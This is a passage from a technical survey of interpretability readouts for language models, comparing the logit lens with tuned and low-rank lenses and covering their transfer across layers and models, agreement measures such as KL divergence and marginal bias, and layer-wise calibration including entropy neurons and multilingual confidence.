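Here A reduces the hidden state to r numbers, and B expands them back to full width. In *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability*, Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni (2026) omit the bias and set r to 1/32 of the width. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, this shrinks the lens from 537 million parameters to 34 million. Across the OLMo, Qwen and Gemma models they tested, the KL divergence at each layer differed from the full tuned lens's by 0.12–0.15 on average.

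The groups disagree about why this works. Trimigno and colleagues argue that full translators are already low-rank, and report an effective rank below 3% of the width for OLMo. But their participation ratio was around half the width, which does not suggest a very small number of directions. Pettyjohn and colleagues tested the idea directly on GPT-2 Small. Cutting a trained translator's correction to rank 64 raised the KL divergence at the last layer by 54%, while training at rank 64 from the start came within 7% of the full lens. They conclude that low-rank training finds a different solution of similar quality. This is possible because two maps need to agree only on the hidden states the model produces, and only in ways that affect the output. The direct test seems more convincing, though it covers only one small model.

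Their results also show that the top token can depend on which lens is used. The rank-64 lens had an average KL divergence of 0.60 nats from GPT-2 Small's final output, compared with 0.54 for the full lens. Yet the two lenses gave the same top token at only 70% of positions on average, and at 57% in the first layer. A rank-384 lens, with as many parameters as the full lens and almost the same divergence, still gave a different top token about a fifth of the time. The top token from an early layer is therefore weak evidence of what the model is predicting there, even when the lens is accurate on average.

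Pettyjohn and colleagues also changed the loss to save memory, because the full loss needs a score for every vocabulary token from every lens. One version compares only the tokens that the final output ranks highest, after rescaling both distributions to sum to one over those tokens. With 256 tokens, it cut peak memory on GPT-2 Small from 16.3 to 4.7 GB and raised the last layer's divergence only from 0.043 to 0.054 nats. Early layers fared much worse, with the average divergence over the first four rising from 1.02 to 1.63 nats even with 512 tokens. Because of the rescaling, this loss does not penalise a lens for putting probability on tokens outside the chosen set, so it is a poor choice for measuring confidence. A second version keeps the top 256 tokens and adds a weighted random sample of 256 others, which gives an unbiased estimate of the full loss. It brought the early-layer average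 back down to 1.06 nats.

With these savings, they trained 482 lenses on Llama 3.3 70B, covering the residual stream and the inputs and outputs of the attention and feedforward sublayers. Training still took about 360 machine-hours on machines with four A100 GPUs each.

Billa's readout changes the form of the map more, by making it nonlinear. On sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," it was right 91% of the time at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, while the logit lens was never right before layer 18. Tuned lenses found answers two to five layers earlier than the logit lens, but still later than the nonlinear readout. The tuned lens was trained to match the model's output and the nonlinear readout to give correct answers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of nonlinearity from the effect of the training target.

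A learned translator does not always make readings more interpretable. *LatentLens* (2026) applies the tuned lens to visual tokens, the vectors that represent parts of an image inside a language model. Compared with the logit lens, the tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points in one of four model pairs and lowered it in the other three. With OLMo and the image encoder CLIP, the share rose in early layers but fell by 31–44 points in layers 24–31. One possible reason is that these models are usually not trained to predict anything at image positions. The final output there may therefore mean little, in which case matching it more closely would not make a reading clearer.

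### Transfer to other layers and texts

A translator trained on one layer often works on nearby layers too. Belrose and colleagues define the transfer penalty as the increase in a translator's cross-entropy when it is moved from the layer it was trained on to another. In Pythia 12B, penalties were low overall, especially between neighbouring layers.

They compared these penalties with the similarity of the layers' covariance matrices, which they had used to measure representational drift. The Spearman rank correlation was −0.78, so a translator usually transferred better between layers whose hidden states varied in similar ways. This supports the idea that the translators correct drift. But nearby layers are similar in many ways, so the correlation alone does not show that similar covariance causes the better transfer.

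The penalty depends on the direction of transfer, whereas covariance similarity does not. It was higher when a translator trained on a layer with the two outlier dimensions was applied to a layer without them than in the reverse case. A translator that has learned to cancel very large values could well make a large error when those values are missing.

Lombardo and colleagues compared the translators of neighbouring layers in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models. For each layer, they found the directions in the hidden state that the translator's correction changes most, and measured how closely those directions matched the next layer's. The similarity rose over roughly the first fifth of the layers, stayed nearly level for the next three-fifths and fell over the last fifth. Swapping translators between neighbouring layers should therefore be safest in the middle of a model, although they did not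 test this.

Readouts also transfer fairly well between types of text. Yom Din and colleagues fitted shortcuts for the 24-layer GPT-2 on news sentences and tested them on Wikipedia, and vice versa. Average top-1 agreement was 5.5% and 8% lower than with shortcuts fitted on the same kind of text as the test. For BERT, it differed by about 1% or less. Both sources are edited English prose, so these results give little evidence about transfer to computer code or other languages.

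### Transfer to fine-tuned models

Belrose and colleagues tested whether a lens trained on a model still works after that model is fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrower task such as holding a conversation. They combined the translators from a lens trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B with the unembedding matrix of Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna.

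On RedPajama, an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data, the copied lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's final output was at worst 0.3 bits per byte higher. A per-byte measure doesn't depend on how a model splits text into tokens. English text typically has about four bytes per token, so the worst case is about 1.2 bits per token, which is not negligible. On a set of conversations with AI assistants, which is closer to Vicuna's intended use, there was no significant difference between the two lenses.

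Trimigno and colleagues found similar results on newer and larger models when they applied lenses from the base versions of Gemma 27B, Qwen 32B and OLMo 32B to the instruction-tuned versions. Compared with full lenses trained directly on the instruction-tuned models, the copied full lenses differed in KL divergence by 0.06–0.13 per layer on average, and the low-rank lenses by 0.16–0.28. The low-rank lenses use much less memory, but the full ones appear safer to reuse on a fine-tuned model.

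## Agreement with the final output

A tuned lens starts as the logit lens, and training then lowers its KL divergence from the final output. Its divergence should therefore be lower than the logit lens's almost by construction, at least on text similar to its training data. Experiments are needed to show how large the gain is and whether it extends to measures that the training did not target.

### Perplexity and KL divergence

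To measure perplexity by layer, researchers apply the readout at every layer to the same text and score its predictions against the actual next tokens. This shows how much information about the next token the readout can extract at each layer. A readout that gives every token the same probability has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, and one that gives the correct tokens very low probability can score even worse. The natural target is the model's own final perplexity, which varies by model.

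Perplexity is only indirect evidence of agreement, because it compares the readout with the text rather than with the model's final output. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that mean log-likelihood, which is essentially cross-entropy with the sign reversed, rises with layer depth across 50 widely downloaded models. Deeper layers predict the text better, but this does not show that they are approaching each model's final output. Perplexity doubles with every bit of cross-entropy, so a graph of raw perplexity exaggerates differences between early layers and makes late layers look almost identical.

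KL divergence is above zero whenever the readout differs from the final output, even if only in confidence, but it does not show how they differ. An average can also hide variation between positions. If the divergence is 0.05 bits at 60% of positions and 5 bits at the rest, the mean is about 2 bits and the median is 0.05 bits. Neither number alone shows that the readout closely matches the final output at most positions and differs greatly from it at the rest.

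### Agreement on the top tokens

Top-1 agreement is easier to interpret than KL divergence, but *From Words to Amino Acids* points out that it can miss large shifts in probability that leave the top token unchanged. It also counts a swap between two nearly tied top tokens as a complete failure. If the final output gives two tokens probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40 and the readout swaps them, the readout scores zero at that position, although the KL divergence is less than 0.001 bits.

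Top-k overlap is the fraction of the final output's k highest-ranked tokens that are also among the readout's k highest-ranked tokens. It is less sensitive to near-ties, but it ignores the order of the top k tokens and counts each one equally. If the final output gives one token a probability of 97%, the other four tokens in its top five share at most 3%, yet they determine 80% of the score. Some studies use a different measure under a similar name. For example, Yom Din and colleagues checked whether the model's top token was anywhere in the readout's top ten.

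All of these scores depend on which tokens the test text contains. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that predictions of function words such as "of" become final in earlier layers than predictions of content words and recalled facts. A rise in average top-1 agreement could therefore come mostly from function words. The same paper reports that early layers tend to rank common tokens first. A readout that always predicts "the" will agree with the final output wherever "the" is also the final top prediction, so an early-layer score is hard to interpret without comparing it to the score of that fixed guess.

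### Marginal bias

Marginal bias measures whether a readout favours some tokens over a whole dataset. It needs two averages for each token v:

p̄(v) = average over all positions of the final output's probability for v

q̄(v) = average over all positions of the readout's probability for v

The bias is the KL divergence between them:

marginal bias = sum over v of p̄(v) · log[p̄(v) / q̄(v)]

A readout's bias is zero when it gives every token the same average probability as the final output does. Belrose and colleagues introduced the measure because bias undermines a common interpretation of the prediction trajectory as a belief that changes in response to evidence. A rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction that an observer can predict. If a lens at layer 10 always gives "piano" a lower probability than the final output does, an observer can predict that the probability will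 rise in later layers, whatever the text. The observer could profit by betting on such tokens if the final output is closer than the lens to how often tokens really occur, which is very likely for a trained model.

Low bias does not make a readout useful. Take a readout that ignores the hidden state and returns p̄ at every position in every text. Its average is p̄ too, so each logarithm in the formula is log 1, and the marginal bias is exactly zero. But it gives the same answer after "The capital of France is" as after "So long and thanks for". KL divergence exposes the problem:

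average KL of the constant readout = entropy of p̄ − average entropy of the final output

The right-hand side is all the information that the context contributes to the model's prediction, and the constant readout misses all of it.

The next table uses invented numbers for a dataset of two positions and a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" and "no". The final output gives "yes" a probability of 90% at the first position and 30% at the second, an average of 60%.

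| Readout | "Yes" at position 1 | "Yes" at position 2 | Top-1 agreement | Average KL | Marginal bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 60% | 60% | 50% | 0.30 bits | 0 bits |
| Tilted towards "yes" | 95% | 65% | 50% | 0.20 bits | 0.15 bits |
| Hesitant | 60% | 40% | 100% | 0.18 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Overconfident | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100% | 1.32 bits | 0.03 bits |

The constant readout has the best marginal bias of the four. The overconfident readout ties for the best top-1 agreement but has by far the worst KL divergence. The tilted readout responds to the text but has the wrong baseline, so a constant correction would remove much of its error. Marginal bias is the only one of the three measures that isolates this baseline error.

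Marginal bias cannot exceed the average KL divergence, because averaging distributions before comparing them cannot increase the divergence between them. A low average KL divergence therefore rules out a large bias, but the average KL divergence can still be high when the bias is low.

If an early layer's hidden state contains almost no information about the final output, a trained lens minimizes its KL loss by returning something close to p̄. Common tokens then rank highest, and the marginal bias is low. Frequent words in an early tuned-lens reading may therefore come from the lens's default output rather than from a guess by the model. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* describes such words as the model's "statistical guesses", but a trained readout would tend to produce them whether or not that description is right.

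### The 2023 measurements

Belrose and colleagues were the first to systematically compare the two lenses. They evaluated each model on a random sample of 16.4 million tokens from its validation data. GPT-2 and BLOOM have no public validation set, so they used text from the Pile, a large public collection, for those two models.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports that the logit lens has a marginal bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, even in the extended version, which keeps the model's last transformer layer. The same quantity measured between the final outputs of two complete models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, is 0.0068 bits, so the lens's bias is roughly 600 to 700 times as large.

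The comparison also shows that marginal bias can miss large differences between models. Pythia 12B has 75 times as many parameters as Pythia 160M and predicts text much better, but their average outputs are nearly identical, presumably because both models learned how common each token is from the same data.

A bias of 4 bits means that the average KL divergence is also at least 4 bits. If the text followed the final output's probabilities, the perplexity of the logit lens would then be at least 16 times that of the full model.

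The perplexity results cover more models. On the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, which share an architecture and training data, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout, and its results varied less between independently trained models. This suggests that some of the ups and downs in a logit-lens curve come from the format in which a particular model stores its predictions rather than from how much it has predicted by each layer.

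Belrose and colleagues used BLOOM 560M to test whether the translator merely does the same job as the last transformer layer. They ran the logit lens and the tuned lens with and without that layer. The tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity in both cases, so the translator corrects something that keeping the last layer does not. They found the same advantage on GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT.

This is strong evidence that a learned affine map predicts text better than the direct readout does. It is less complete as evidence of agreement with the final output, because most of the published comparison is in perplexity. KL divergence is reported for Vicuna 13B, where even a lens copied from LLaMA substantially outperformed the logit lens. The test text came from the same sources as the lenses' training text, which favours the tuned lens to some degree.

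### The logit lens on current models

More recent studies mostly measure agreement directly. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when an open model can stand in for a closed one in interpretability research. As part of this, they applied the logit lens to four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and to Llama 3.1 8B. They used 500 yes-or-no questions about short passages and applied the lens only at the last position of each prompt, where the answer begins.

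In every model, the median KL divergence between the direct readout and the final output fell below 0.1 nats (0.14 bits) only in the last one to three layers. Even in those layers, up to half of the prompts could have had a much higher divergence.

They also tracked the log-odds of "true" against "false", the difference between the two tokens' logits. Before the first layer, this value depended mainly on the token that opens the assistant's turn, and they advise treating it there as a baseline. Almost all of the separation between questions whose correct answer was "true" and the other questions appeared in the second half of the layers. Log-odds can be accurate well before the whole distribution is, because they don't depend on how much probability the readout gives to other words.

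*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) uses the logit lens to measure KL divergence and top-5 overlap between intermediate readouts and the final output, in Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 8 to 32 billion. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) applies the same measures to the Qwen 2.5 family and to versions trained for long written reasoning, on school mathematics problems and a sentence-completion test. Both papers use the measures to study how much layers at different depths contribute, and the first concludes that layers in the second half mainly refine the output distribution.

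Relying on the logit lens weakens that kind of argument, because logit-lens divergence can be high even after the model has formed its prediction. However, these papers also report experiments that skip layers and measure how the output changes, which do not depend on a readout.

### Where a learned map helps and where it does not

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) reports that a learned linear lens raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers to 0.30–0.36, from about 0.05–0.08 with the logit lens, one of the larger recent gains. The models had 12 layers and 125 million parameters, and many of their internal units could take values only between 0 and 1, to make them easier to read. The results come from a single training run at one small scale.

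In one example, Oskin used the text "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completes with "worst", and decoded what each attention and feedforward part adds to the residual stream rather than the whole hidden state. With the logit lens, words related to the answer appeared only in layers 9–11. With the tuned lens, a feedforward update at layer 3 already promoted "worst", and one at layer 5 decoded to "opposite".

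The example probably overstates the difference between the lenses, because the logit-lens readings all come from the last position, while Oskin took each tuned-lens reading from whichever position gave the most relevant words. That choice may account for some of the six-layer advantage. "Worst" became the top-ranked token only in the last three layers, so these early readings show what goes into the prediction more than they show agreement with it.

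Billa also found large gains in the share of geography prompts answered correctly. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, this share rose from 26% with the logit lens to 70% with a tuned lens. Billa reports that the model itself was 60% accurate on Gemma's geography prompts. If the 70% and 60% figures cover the same prompts, the tuned lens must disagree with the final output on about a tenth of them or more. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean closer agreement, even for a lens trained only to match the model's output.

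Another of Billa's results shows why it helps to check the last layer first. At the final layer of a Qwen model, the logit lens was right on 0.2% of geography prompts and the tuned lens on 58%. The logit lens, applied as defined, equals the model's final output at that layer, so representational drift cannot explain the gap, but a missing or repeated normalisation step might. Billa treats the Qwen result as an artefact that the tuned lens removes, but a similar anomaly remained in Gemma. Billa still found the logit lens better than the tuned lens for choosing a layer at which to steer a model.

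The results on images are much less favourable. The *LatentLens* team asked GPT-5 whether any of a lens's top five words related to the corresponding part of an image. These are the average shares of interpretable positions across layers:

| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B + SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3 8B + DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2 7B + SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% |
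| OLMo 7B + CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% |

GPT-5's verdict matched the majority of human annotators in 84% of 1,020 test cases, so the smaller differences may not be real. The nine-point fall for OLMo is more likely to be real.

Chlenski and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with tuned lenses on 100 held-out prompts, and the results did not suggest that the choice of lens mattered much. They call this check exploratory because it used one random seed and only some of the layers.

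These studies differ in several ways that could explain the mixed results, including the type of token. The final output is a meaningful target in ordinary text, but it may not be at the image positions in the *LatentLens* study, where the output was not trained. Even a good next-word prediction there may not describe the image. For one picture containing the written word "couch", the logit lens returned "potato", which is a sensible next word but describes the image poorly. The *LatentLens* method, which looks for similar hidden states in a large set of captions, returned "couch".

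The amount and variety of training data differ too. Belrose and colleagues used about 66 million tokens of general text per lens. *LatentLens* used about 1.15 million visual tokens from 2,000 images, roughly one token for every 15 parameters in a translator for OLMo 7B. A small training set could explain some of the damage in late layers, where the logit lens already worked well and the translator had little to correct. The paper reports only interpretability for this comparison. KL divergence on held-out images would help show whether the lenses failed to match the model's output or matched an output that was itself uninformative. Chlenski and colleagues trained their lenses on the same kind of yes-or-no question that they tested, which avoids a mismatch between training and test data but gives no evidence about other text.

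The choice of measure may matter most. Chlenski and colleagues used the tuned lens to compare models with one another. They calculated the squared correlation between two models' log-odds at a given depth. Shifting or scaling all of one model's values by a constant does not change this score. If one model gives log-odds of 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts and another gives 11, 12 and 13, the correlation is perfect, although the second model is far more confident of "true". A tuned lens could therefore correct a large constant bias without changing the score. Their check supports their conclusions about similarity between models, but it is very weak evidence against the tuned lens as a predictor of the final output.

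A learned map is therefore easiest to justify on ordinary text, when there is enough varied training data and the evaluation measure is close to the training target. Researchers also do not always want closer agreement with the final output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) recounts the objection that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer on prompts with unstated intermediate steps, which is one reason researchers developed the Jacobian lens.

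### The same measures with a vocabulary of twenty

Protein language models show how much these measures depend on vocabulary size. Their tokens are essentially the 20 standard amino acids. Many of these models fill in hidden amino acids using the context on both sides, instead of predicting the next one.

The KL divergence from any final output to a uniform readout is at most the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 4.3 bits for a protein model with 20 tokens and 17 bits for Llama 3, with about 128,000. A divergence of 2 bits is nearly half of this maximum in the protein model and about an eighth of it in Llama 3. Chance agreement varies even more with vocabulary size. Two random sets of five tokens overlap by 25% on average with a 20-token vocabulary and by about 0.004% with Llama 3's. *From Words to Amino Acids* uses top-1 agreement instead of comparing longer lists because the protein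 vocabulary is so small.

The study covers 26 models from seven families. Its main readout is a tuned lens trained on about 435,000 protein sequences and tested on 40 others. For models that fill in hidden amino acids, the researchers trained and scored the lens only at the hidden positions, where the model has to make a real prediction.

KL divergence generally fell with depth in all seven families. In many models, it changed little at first and fell clearly only in later layers, while top-1 agreement was already fairly high in the early layers and stayed stable through much of the network. In the larger ESM2 models, however, top-1 agreement rose most in the final layers.

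The researchers conclude that the top prediction is often fixed well before the last layer, and that later layers mainly adjust confidence. The two curves fit that conclusion, but the early agreement could also come from how common some amino acids are. With only 20 tokens, some are common enough to be the final output's top choice at many positions. A tuned lens that learned little from an early hidden state would predict those and agree with the final output fairly often. Comparing the early layers with a constant readout would show how much of their agreement depends on the particular protein.

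## Calibration at each layer

In the protein models, the later layers seemed mainly to adjust confidence after the top prediction had settled. Calibration measures show whether such adjustments bring confidence closer to accuracy.

### Measures of calibration

To compute ECE, researchers group predictions into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. They then compare the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy, the share of predictions that were right:

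ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) · |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a readout makes five predictions with 0.9 confidence and gets three right, then makes five with 0.5 confidence and gets two right.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each bin holds half of the predictions, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.3. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Perfectly calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, underconfident bins lie above it, and overconfident bins, including both in this example, lie below it.

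The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right prediction counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It is 0.29 in the example. If the readout had given all ten predictions a confidence of 0.5, its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score 0.25. Both scores would be better, but the confidence would no longer help separate right predictions from wrong ones. AUROC measures how well confidence separates them. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.60 in the example and would be 0.50 for the constant readout.

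A layer can be perfectly calibrated but almost useless. Suppose an early layer always gives its top token a probability of 2%, and that token is right 2% of the time. All the predictions fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score also looks excellent, at about 0.02, because low confidence in a wrong prediction adds little to the score. A graph of ECE by depth should therefore appear beside a graph of accuracy.

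The choice of readout changes that accuracy. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that, for a 12-layer model and 204,800 tokens of text, the top token after the first layer was right 3.0% of the time with the logit lens and 9.0% with the tuned lens. After the eighth layer, the figures were 17.0% and 24.6%. An average confidence of 17% at that layer would match the logit lens's accuracy but would be too low for the tuned lens.

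ECE can also change sharply when confidences barely change. If a readout gives every prediction a confidence of 0.5 and half are right, its ECE is 0. Suppose the confidence of each right prediction then rises to 0.501 and that of each wrong one falls to 0.499. If a bin boundary lies at 0.5, one bin now has an accuracy of 100% and the other 0%, and ECE jumps to about 0.5. Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) analyse such jumps in *How Flawed Is ECE?* and propose a smoothed version of the measure. In their tests on image classifiers, binned ECE stayed close to the smoothed version, so such jumps may be rare in practice, but they did not test readouts from intermediate layers.

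### Three definitions of a layer's confidence

Researchers define an intermediate layer's confidence in three main ways. They can take the probability of the layer's top token and check whether that token is right. They can take the layer's probability for the token that the final layer will choose and check whether the final answer is right. On multiple-choice questions, they can also keep only the answer letters and rescale their probabilities to add up to one.

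Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is B, and B is also the final layer's top prediction. At some earlier layer, the readout gives "the" a probability of 0.40, B 0.18, A 0.06, and C and D 0.03 each. The remaining 0.30 is spread over other tokens.

| Definition | Confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's own top token | 0.40 (for "the") | Wrong |
| The final layer's choice | 0.18 (for B) | Right |
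| Answer options only | 0.60 (for B) | Right |

The starting point of an ECE curve also depends on how confidence is defined. If confidence is the probability of the layer's own top token, confidence and accuracy can both start near zero, so ECE is low. If confidence is the probability of the final layer's choice, accuracy is the same at every layer because it depends only on the final answer. When the model is right 60% of the time and an early layer gives its eventual answers almost no probability, ECE at that layer is about 0.60. If confidence is computed over the answer options only, a layer that spreads probability evenly across four letters has a confidence of 0.25 and an accuracy of about 25%, so ECE is again near zero.

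*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the final layer's choice because users see only the final answer and need to know how far to trust it. Its ECE therefore measures how well an early layer's probability predicts whether the model's final answer is correct.

The definition in Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), *Calibration Across Layers*, is less clear. The main text describes the top token over the whole vocabulary, but an appendix describes probabilities over the answer letters. They report an accuracy of about 25% in the early layers on four-option questions, which suggests that they compared only the letters. If they had used the whole vocabulary, an early layer's top token would seldom be an answer letter, and accuracy would be near zero.

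### Late confidence correction

Joshi and colleagues applied the logit lens to Microsoft's Phi-2, which has 32 layers numbered 0 to 31. On the 4,705 humanities questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, accuracy stayed near chance until layer 22 and settled by layer 26. Expected calibration error (ECE) and maximum calibration error (MCE) rose from layer 25 to layer 28, then fell through layer 31.

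Accuracy hardly changed after layer 26, so later changes in ECE must come mostly from changes in confidence. The reliability diagrams for MMLU's science and technology questions show the same pattern, with confidence first moving further above accuracy and then back towards it. Joshi and colleagues call the last stage a confidence correction phase. They also found such a phase in three other models, though the timing differed.

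| Model | Accuracy settles | ECE rises | ECE falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Layer 26 | Layers 25–28 | Layers 28–31 |
| Llama 3 8B | Layer 17 | Layers 25–28 | Layers 28–31 |
| Mistral 7B | Layer 24 | Layers 24–28 | Layers 28–31 |
| Llama 2 7B | Layer 27 | Layers 25–27 | Layers 28–31 |

ECE starts to rise eight layers after accuracy settles in Llama 3 8B, but before accuracy settles in Llama 2 7B. Overconfidence therefore does not follow directly from the model reaching its answer. The fall in ECE over the last few layers is the most consistent part of the pattern.

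The pattern is less clear outside MMLU. Joshi and colleagues also tested grammatical judgements, everyday cause and effect, film reviews and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Phi-2's accuracy on these rose gradually through the later layers, which makes it hard to separate improvements in calibration from improvements in accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the readouts were persistently underconfident.

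### The calibration direction

Joshi and colleagues then looked for a direction in the residual stream that controls the correction. They took the updates made by the last three layers of Phi-2, scaled each to length one, and averaged them:

c = average over the last three layers of [h(l) − h(l−1)] / ‖h(l) − h(l−1)‖

Adding a small multiple of the direction c to the hidden state in the upper layers during inference lowered ECE and MCE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from the humanities questions also worked on other parts of MMLU and on TruthfulQA, so it is not specific to one set of questions.

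The experiment shows that moving the hidden state can change calibration without changing the answers. It is weaker evidence that Phi-2 has a dedicated control for confidence. Adding c earlier supplies part of what the last three layers would add anyway, because c is the average of their updates. The logit lens leaves those updates out, so some improvement in its readings is unsurprising. Adding random vectors of the same length would help show whether the direction of c matters.

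Directions similar to the one that works in Phi-2 gave no consistent improvement in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B. ECE still falls in the late layers of all three models, so the correction does not depend on having such a direction.

### A replication on fake news

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, looked for the same late correction in a different task. They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on classifying news articles as real or fake, without task-specific training. The models answered A or B, and the researchers randomised which letter meant "real" so that a bias towards A would not distort the results.

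On the original articles, ECE rose and then fell in the upper layers for every combination of the three models and three datasets. Final calibration varied widely. Llama 3 8B finished with an ECE of 0.016 and 86.9% accuracy on the LUN dataset, but an ECE of 0.173 and 59.6% accuracy on GossipCop.

The researchers then used four test sets in which a language model had rewritten fake stories in the style of CNN or *The New York Times* and real ones in the style of tabloids. Accuracy fell to 56–69% of its original value, and ECE rose by 0.23–0.35. On the most damaging set, accuracy was below 50% in all nine combinations. Even so, confidence in the upper layers stayed near 0.95.

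Sensational and emotional language harmed calibration the most. In a separate comparison of articles with their rewrites, these styles raised ECE by 0.22–0.40, while objective and neutral rewrites changed it by between −0.03 and +0.10. GPT-3.5 wrote all the versions, so some of the difference may reflect how that model writes sensational text.

The drop in accuracy explains much of the increase in ECE. On LUN, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell by about 38 percentage points on average across the rewritten test sets, and ECE rose by 0.32. The late layers may lower confidence by an amount that suits familiar text, without detecting which answers are wrong. This correction would work well on the original articles and fail when accuracy dropped. Singh and colleagues point out that the rewrites might also hurt performance on any task because they are unusual. Testing the models on the topics of the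 same rewritten articles would help separate the two explanations.

### Entropy neurons

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes one way a model can change its confidence late without changing its answer. They studied neurons in the last layer's feedforward network. Each neuron adds a vector to the residual stream. The vector's direction is fixed, and its length depends on how active the neuron is.

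Entropy neurons, described earlier as a source of error in the logit lens, add length to the hidden state in directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. Stolfo and colleagues call these directions an effective null space, which covers about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small. If the added length doubles the divisor in the final normalisation, the top token's probability could fall from 0.87 to 0.67, but the tokens' ranking would not change.

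To test this mechanism, the researchers fixed individual neurons at their average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then repeated the test with the normalisation's scale held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. This is good evidence that entropy neurons work largely through normalisation.

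Entropy neurons also appear in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. When a text repeats an earlier sequence, they make the model less confident that the repetition will continue. Lower confidence raises the model's loss when its prediction is right but limits the loss when it is wrong. Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which shift the output towards or away from overall token frequencies and so change confidence through the logits themselves.

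Entropy neurons in the last layer cannot explain all of the late correction in Phi-2, because ECE falls over three layers. Joshi and colleagues tested the role of the null space by removing the smallest 5%, 10% and 15% of the unembedding matrix's singular values, which measure how much it scales inputs along different directions. Accuracy barely changed, and ECE fluctuated only slightly.

However, that test leaves the main effect of entropy neurons intact. The normalisation uses the whole hidden state before the unembedding matrix acts on it, so removing the null space from the matrix does not remove the length that the neurons have added. They can still shrink every logit. The calibration direction is not confined to the null space, which is stronger evidence for another mechanism.

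### Calibration in other languages

Zhou and colleagues measured calibration in eight model families and more than 100 languages. Final-layer confidence was usually much less reliable outside English. On a multilingual version of MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.046 in English and an average of 0.231 across the other 14 languages. Olmo 3 was an exception, with similarly poor calibration in English and other languages.

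They then measured the final answer's probability at each layer. For English, ECE fell steadily through to the last layer. For most other languages, it was lowest a few layers earlier. In Llama 3.1 8B, using layer 29 instead of the last of 32 layers lowered ECE by more than 0.13 for German and 0.16 for Hindi, but raised it slightly for English.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the last layers specialise in producing English, and that this lowers confidence in other languages. Earlier research found that the middle layers share representations across languages, which fits this idea. The gap between English and other languages was also smaller in Qwen3, which was trained on 119 languages, than in Qwen2.5, which was trained on 29. This evidence is correlational, because no experiment changes the amount of English training while holding the rest of the model fixed.

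Averaging several layers gave larger gains than picking one. The researchers used separate validation questions to find layers with a lower average ECE than the last layer, then averaged those layers' distributions. In a further version, LACE, they chose the layers separately for each language. The table covers Llama 3.1 8B and Aya, a model built for many languages.

| Source of confidence | Llama 3.1 ECE | Llama 3.1 Brier | Aya ECE | Aya Brier |
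|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.244 | 0.305 |
| Best single layer | 0.143 | 0.228 | 0.176 | 0.271 |
| Average of good layers | 0.118 | 0.202 | 0.131 | 0.238 |
| LACE | 0.060 | 0.205 | 0.114 | 0.227 |

The improvements are smaller when measured by Brier score than by ECE. For Llama 3.1, moving to the best single layer cut ECE by more than a third but barely changed the Brier score. Averaging lowered the Brier score by about 12%. It also raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.74, so the average was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. These results are stronger evidence for averaging than the ECE figures alone.

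Some of the reported ECEs are higher than the standard formula allows. For Llama 3.1 on Chinese questions, accuracy was 23.1%, average confidence was 22.2% on right answers and 23.6% on wrong ones, and the reported ECE was 0.419. ECE cannot exceed the average distance between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), which here is 0.231 × 0.778 + 0.769 × 0.236 = 0.36. Zhou and colleagues attribute the unusual result to below-chance accuracy, but the limit applies at any accuracy.

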